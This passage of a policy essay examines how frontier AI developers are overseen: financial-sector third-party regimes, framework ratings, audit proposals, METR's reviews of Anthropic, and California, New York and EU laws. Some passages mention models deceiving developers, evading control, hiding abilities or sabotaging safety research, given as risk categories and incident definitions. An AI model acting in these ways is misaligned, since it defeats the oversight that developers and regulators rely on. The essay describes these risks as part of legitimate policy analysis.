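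Banks already depend heavily on such suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Regulators can also supervise some suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers outside providers of cloud computing, software and data analytics to financial firms, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. That description would probably fit a developer that sells access to its models. However, only providers that the three European financial authorities designate as "critical" are overseen at EU level. The authorities start the designation process from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts,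 according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

On 18 November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical providers under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. The overseer can demand documents and inspect premises, and can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. But it can only recommend changes to how the provider manages risk. If the provider ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service, which threatens the provider's sales.

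Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament granted the necessary powers in 2023. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee them together. The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it named five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026).

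British regulators now oversee subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all frontier developers with frontier safety frameworks. But the oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Under this regime, regulators can ask Google Cloud how banks would cope if a data centre failed, but not whether a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the answer affects the service to banks.

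Cyberattacks are a partial exception. If a developer's model could break into banks, or a thief could use stolen weights to do so, financial regulators would have an obvious interest. But they could use this regime only if the Treasury had designated the developer, and the Treasury designates companies because banks depend on them. A developer with a very dangerous model could therefore stay outside the regime if no bank used the model.

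### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

These gaps matter more in Britain than in the EU because Britain has no general AI law to fill them. In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. An advantage of this approach is that regulators can use what they already know without waiting for Parliament to define AI. The FCA, for example, knows how bad advice harms savers, and a hospital regulator knows how equipment fails.

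The approach works less well for a company training a general-purpose model, because the company is not a bank or a hospital and its safety framework mostly concerns dangers that arise outside any one industry. UK AISI has the relevant expertise and tests frontier models, but it relies on developers to cooperate. New York has combined the two approaches by giving its financial regulator responsibility for oversight under its dedicated AI law.

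The FCA may slightly widen what it regulates. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director there, published a review of how AI could change consumer finance. He recommended that the FCA examine whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need financial regulation, because people increasingly use them for decisions about money, according to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026). Such regulation could make a developer accountable for a chatbot's pension advice, but it would be poorly suited to judging how the developer protects its model weights.

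A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks on AI and disclosure of risks and incidents.

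The case for this order is reasonable, since the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese and a British law alone might have little influence on them. But the UK's rules for critical third parties already bind the subsidiaries of American companies, because those companies want to sell to British banks. Britain could use access to its market in the same way for AI safety. Even if other countries agree to the compact, someone in Britain will have to carry out the independent checks, and no existing regulator has the legal power to make a developer submit to them.

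## What outside reviews of safety frameworks have found

Outsiders have reviewed frontier safety frameworks without legal power to demand access, some using published documents and others using whatever a developer agreed to share with them. Their results help show whether criteria from older industries fit these frameworks and how much access developers give voluntarily.

### Grading twelve frameworks

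In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research group SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI, so the study is a fairly direct test of whether existing standards can be used to judge the frameworks.

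The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and decides what is acceptable, which safeguards it uses, and who oversees its decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or as economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that never mentions such a limit gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that partly covers it gets 25%, on a scale that goes up to 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others checked it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

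| Area | Highest company score | Median | Score for copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, since Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets yet. Falling short of the scores in the last column is harder to excuse, because those scores require only commitments that at least one of the twelve companies has already made. A typical company could triple its score by adopting its competitors' commitments.

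No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The companies' measures against losing control of a model were mostly research plans. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

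Governance had by far the highest combined score and risk analysis had the lowest, which resembles what auditors found when they examined online platforms for the EU. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of risk analysis for frontier AI may still have to be invented. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) identifies the same gap, a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking model capabilities to it.

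A high score would not show that a framework is adequate. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made certain commitments, and acknowledge that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high. Their method also gives higher scores for firm commitments. In February 2026, after the scoring, Anthropic turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the industry. That change would probably have lowered its score, whatever its effect on safety.

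The scores also depend partly on who does the scoring and what they count. Meta got 21% in this study, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but only 5% from another project, AI Lab Watch, which considers much more than the framework. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, as the study discloses. The four researchers discussed their scores until they mostly agreed, but this does not show that a separate team would have reached similar scores. ISAE 3000 requires that kind of consistency before an auditor may use a set of criteria. Because SaferAI published its reasoning, another group could fairly easily repeat the exercise to check.

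### Designing a compliance review

A study of published frameworks cannot show whether companies follow them. Some breaches are visible from outside. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports them. If a company skips a test it promised to run internally, however, only someone with access to the company is likely to notice.

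Homewood and colleagues describe how a compliance review with such access might work. They pose six practical questions and suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and a firm that tests models | An accounting firm and experts in the relevant dangers |
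| What do they see? | Public documents and organisation charts | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Also evidence of daily practice, code and monitoring systems |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework's own text | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A public summary, with details for selected parties |
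| What happens after a breach? | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The second row matters most for catching errors that the company has missed. For example, filters were missing on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and staff apparently did not know, so interviews might not have helped. An organisation chart would show who was responsible for the filters, and internal reports would describe how they were supposed to work. To find the gap, a reviewer would probably have needed to inspect the settings or the logs, which only the comprehensive version provides for.

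None of the three versions makes a company hold back a model until it complies with everything. That seems right, since a delay over late meeting minutes would do little good. But someone has to decide in advance which areas are "key", and in a voluntary review that would probably be the company.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that occurred through third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, and a reviewer who can read a developer's code could leak it. Developers could reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive files in a supervised room. Staff may also censor themselves in interviews, though research on other industries suggests that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

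### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that customers can tell how much an outside auditor took on trust when passing a model. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, assumes less and considers the company as a whole, including models that only its staff use.

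The paper recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change the audit's conclusion.

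AAL-4 would be more demanding than an ordinary financial audit, because even reasonable assurance leaves some chance that a careful fraud succeeds. AI auditors also face the difficulty of confirming that the model they test is the one customers use. At a low assurance level, an auditor might accept the developer's word for this. To rule out deception, the auditor would need a way to prove that the two models were identical without taking the weights away to compare them.

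The levels have no fixed period of validity. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once one of them no longer holds. They propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and software to watch for changes in between.

The proposal draws lessons from industries with longer experience of auditing. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers, so secrecy need not prevent a review. Auditors should disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also recommends a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with government approval of its standards and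 the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from the proposal, though the oversight body would also restrict those organisations.

### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes a more limited role for outsiders in its report on third-party assessments. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance, and it says that assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it.

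It describes confirmation in practical detail. An assessor can repeat a test whose result was surprising or close to a threshold, and may find that small changes in wording alter the result. The assessor can also ask whether the test measures the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, might show only that a model knows general microbiology, when the worry is whether it can help someone make a weapon. Or the assessor can follow the argument from test results to the release decision and look for places where the company treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

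This last kind of review could come close to an adequacy review. But the Forum describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and widen an audit when problems emerge. The Forum reasonably points out that few organisations can do this work and that it has no technical standards yet. Outside assessment might therefore have to start small, but that does not justify letting the developer decide how far it goes.

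### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has more experience with outside reviews than most organisations. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted text.

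METR's May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the survey poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility that became the central issue later in the year.

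METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, but it said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. An auditor who gives only a pass or a fail would have trouble expressing a useful finding like this. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR also published an updated review that accounted for the expected changes.

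METR also ran a pilot with four competing developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from misaligned AI agents inside these companies. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot shows that rivals can take part in the same outside assessment during the same month.

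METR has also tested models before release, but has had trouble developing tests that keep up with the models' abilities. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

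As models become too capable for the available tests, outside assessors have to rely more on the developer's own records. Access to those records matters more than it did when assessors could learn most of what they needed by trying the model. Assessors also depend more on the developer, which can decline to share the records.

### The August Risk Report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change any of its conclusions.

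METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement concerned a single phrase. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures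 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A company with an estimate of 1.97 can truthfully say that the estimate is below 2, but most readers would assume a larger margin. Leaving out that kind of doubt in a share prospectus could make an opinion misleading under the Omnicare ruling. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, and Anthropic chose to let METR read both. The voluntary arrangement worked well in this case, except that readers of the public report had to wait until November for the correction.

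### Eleven weeks with internal data

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask for or receive access to try them.

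METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

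That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. With other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Readers who see only the index therefore cannot tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The aim, as METR quotes it, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

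The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say where Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether a finding depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

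This kind of secrecy is normal in auditing. Financial auditors do not publish their clients' invoices, but investors accept their opinions because they know which accounting rules the auditors applied and that PCAOB inspectors can open the files. Readers of METR's conclusion have neither safeguard. They have to trust METR's judgment, and METR says they must do so more than would be ideal.

METR has taken some care to deserve that trust. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. An unpaid assessor can therefore face a temptation similar to the one fees created for Arthur Andersen, because it has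 few other ways to get the information it needs.

Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this and could report only that the check did not happen. Bot Mutiny does not give Anthropic's reason, which may have been a good one, but an assessor in a voluntary review cannot require the company to go through with a check.

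The assessment still had some influence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal reading of the report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), quotes this conclusion and urges Congress to subpoena the full report. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, though it is hard to say how much METR's work contributed to the announcement.

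### Annual audits and 110-day releases

The reviews came out fairly slowly compared with new models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. METR's conclusion about Anthropic's models of 15 July came out 113 days later, or about one release cycle. METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that its claims cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so do not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

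An annual review would be slower still. A company that releases a model every 110 days would release three or four between reviews. A model released at a random point in the year would wait six months on average for the next review, and the company would probably have released one or two successors by then. Anthropic moved slightly faster than that 110-day pace in the summer of 2026, when METR's evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 appeared 84 days apart.

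But not everything that an auditor checks changes this quickly. Gomez and colleagues divide the subjects of an audit into three levels, according to where a catastrophic risk could arise, and compare how fast the findings at each level go out of date:

- **Models:** findings on dangerous abilities or filters age fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around the safeguards. These audits also cost the most and are the most likely to hold up a release.
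- **Surrounding systems:** access controls, logging and incident response change more slowly, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
- **Governance:** decision rights and lines of escalation seldom change, so findings last longest and cost least.

An annual review is probably frequent enough for governance, which is most of what Anthropic's yearly review of procedural compliance would cover. But capability tests and filters need a new assessment whenever the model changes, so an annual review is too infrequent for them. The AIUC's rule that certain events should trigger a reassessment would suit them better than any fixed date.

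Gomez and colleagues think an internal audit department could do some of the more frequent work. Its staff would report to the board and could have continuous access to records that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. Such a department could have caught the missing filters much sooner. But it would still belong to the company, so outsiders would have to take its findings on trust unless someone independent also checked them. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers obtained any assurance about compliance with their safety frameworks.

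### What developers kept control of

METR's work weakens several common objections to outside review. Anthropic let outsiders read unredacted reports and internal training metrics, apparently without losing its secrets. METR published criticism of the company, including the counting error, and got further access afterwards. A small team also reached a useful conclusion within three months, even though the field has no agreed standards.

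However, Anthropic kept some control at every stage. It could decline individual requests for information and drop part of the work. Depending on the agreement, it could also edit, redact or veto what METR wrote. It was not obliged to change a report, a threshold or a release date in response to METR's reviews. It used most of these powers sparingly, and some of the redactions may have been in the public interest, if they did keep other developers from speeding up. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, which would make METR less dependent on one-off agreements, but Anthropic would still decide whether to grant it.

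It is also unclear how far this experience applies to other developers. The most detailed reviews concern Anthropic, which had the highest score in SaferAI's study and volunteered for the scrutiny. A developer with more to hide could refuse a review, or agree to the minimalist version and announce only that it took place.

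## Laws that require developers to publish and follow a framework

Anthropic volunteered for METR's reviews and could have ended them at any time. It also wrote its safety framework voluntarily, but since 1 January 2026 California has required Anthropic and the other largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has a more demanding one.

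### How SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the earlier bill.

The law covers frontier models, which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might eventually pose a catastrophic risk too, but deferred the issue.

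A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if the model carries out most of it.

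A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The requirement to "comply with" the framework makes following it a legal duty. Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test risked only embarrassment, unless it had also misled investors or customers.

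The developer then has several recurring duties:

- **When it releases a model**, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.
- **Every three months**, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
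- **Once a year**, it must review its framework. If it makes a material change at any time, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **After a critical safety incident**, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. This fills a gap in securities and consumer law, because the state does not need to find an investor or customer whom the statement misled. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption covers only statements, so a developer cannot use it to excuse breaking its framework.

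The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer would have to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of model weights as unauthorised access only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only category that does not require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

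Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law gives no one the right to inspect a developer's records routinely. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and these employees may often be the state's best source of information.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

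New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the earlier version as requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on amendments that removed the release restriction and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

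New York's RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in who oversees developers and how fast they must report. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York, will oversee large developers, publish annual reports and have the power to write regulations. California's reports go to an emergency agency with many other duties. New York's permanent office could build up expertise from one report to the next, as bank examiners do, but it lacks their power to approve or reject a risk model.

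### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the developer. More importantly, providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity, even if their own policies don't commit them to it. A developer might be able to comply with California's law by following a framework that contains almost no commitments, but that would not be enough to comply with the EU's.

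The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow the Code must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories write a framework covering at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they define measurable tiers and explain which are acceptable. They send the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and they also send a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified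 after a proper search.

The Code's incident rules cover some events that California's leave out. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The developer still drafts its own tiers, as in California, but the Commission can reject its reasoning based on its own tests. This gives the EU a legal basis for reviewing whether frameworks are adequate, although the Commission will need criteria for these reviews and so far has few.

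### Fines measured against revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $185 million a day. The table shows how long Anthropic would take, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
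| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

At the same rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion over a full year, making the maximum EU fine about $2 billion. California would have to prove 2,000 violations of the most serious kind to collect that much. Illinois also requires outside audits, which may do more than a fine to reveal breaches.

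Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%, or about $9 million a day, but its framework requires one more week of testing before release. By waiting, the company would lose about $65 million in revenue, while the fine for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, and many customers would buy a week later, but the fine is still much too small to make the company wait.

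The total could be larger, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A court might treat a skipped test as one violation or count every day the model was on sale. A finding that the company had broken the law would also help investors sue, and might worry business customers. These indirect costs are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but they arise only if someone discovers the breach.

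### The incentive to write vaguely

Under SB 53, developers write the thresholds they have to obey, so two companies with similar models could make different promises. One could promise that 20 testers will spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards of any model that scores above 60% on a virology test, while the other could promise "appropriate" safeguards for any model that it judges to give "significant" help to attackers.

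Vaguer wording in a framework is legally safer, as it is in promises to investors. Suppose the first company's testers stop after 180 hours, and the second company does no testing because its managers consider the model harmless. The first company has broken its framework, and any auditor could prove it from the time sheets. The second has probably complied, although its model may be more dangerous.

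Public ratings such as SaferAI's counter the incentive to write vague frameworks, because they reward firm wording. SB 53 also requires developers to publish their frameworks, so customers and journalists can see when one is vague. But a low grade from a nonprofit does a company little harm, and frameworks were already vague about acceptable risk before SB 53 attached penalties to them.

The law also does not ensure that auditors have usable criteria. It prescribes only the subjects a framework must cover, so an auditor would still have to reject a threshold too vague to apply consistently.

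A developer can also change a rule that it no longer wants to follow. It has to publish a justification, which creates a useful record, but nobody has to approve it. The 30-day period seems to let a developer change its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish the change a few weeks later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

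OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required the safeguards only if high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

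Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this. It concluded that the model did not have long-range autonomy, relying on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

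OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises that the model can handle "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Both statements can be true, because a user may supervise a long task and correct the model along the way. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, ran the tests and decided where to draw the line.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the rule did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading may still be what its staff originally meant. But a company that already knows its test results can choose whichever reading of an unclear rule suits it, so the Midas Project made a stronger point when it argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

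The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine, lawsuit or ruling over the release has become public, so nobody outside OpenAI has settled which reading is right.

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, made in September, depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In it, OpenAI promised to assign every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, the same four as in the EU's Code. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

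OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This reply seems weak on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so assessing the models under it could not have replaced the missing tier. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, but SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the assessments and their results when they release a model.

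The September complaint is easier to check because OpenAI's promise was specific. An outsider could compare the framework with three model reports and see that the tiers were missing. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for its complaint.

### The case for evidence first

California chose this light approach deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defended that approach for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

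1. AI changes so quickly that a detailed law may fix the wrong rules in place.
2. Waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm.
3. Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so they should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them.
4. Government bodies should check what the developers say.
5. Legislators can use the resulting evidence to write better rules later.

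Events in 2026 strongly support the first step. METR's hardest software tasks, for example, were no longer enough to find the limits of Claude Mythos 5. If legislators had written a score on such a test into law two years earlier, every leading model might now exceed it, and regulators could not use the threshold to tell which models were dangerous. Even SB 53's simple figure of 10²⁶ operations may become outdated if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to such definitions every year, although only the legislature can make them.

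The approach has already produced some evidence. The Midas Project could make its accusations because OpenAI had to publish its framework. Similar laws followed in New York and Illinois, which Ziosi and colleagues see as a sign that others can learn from California's experiment.

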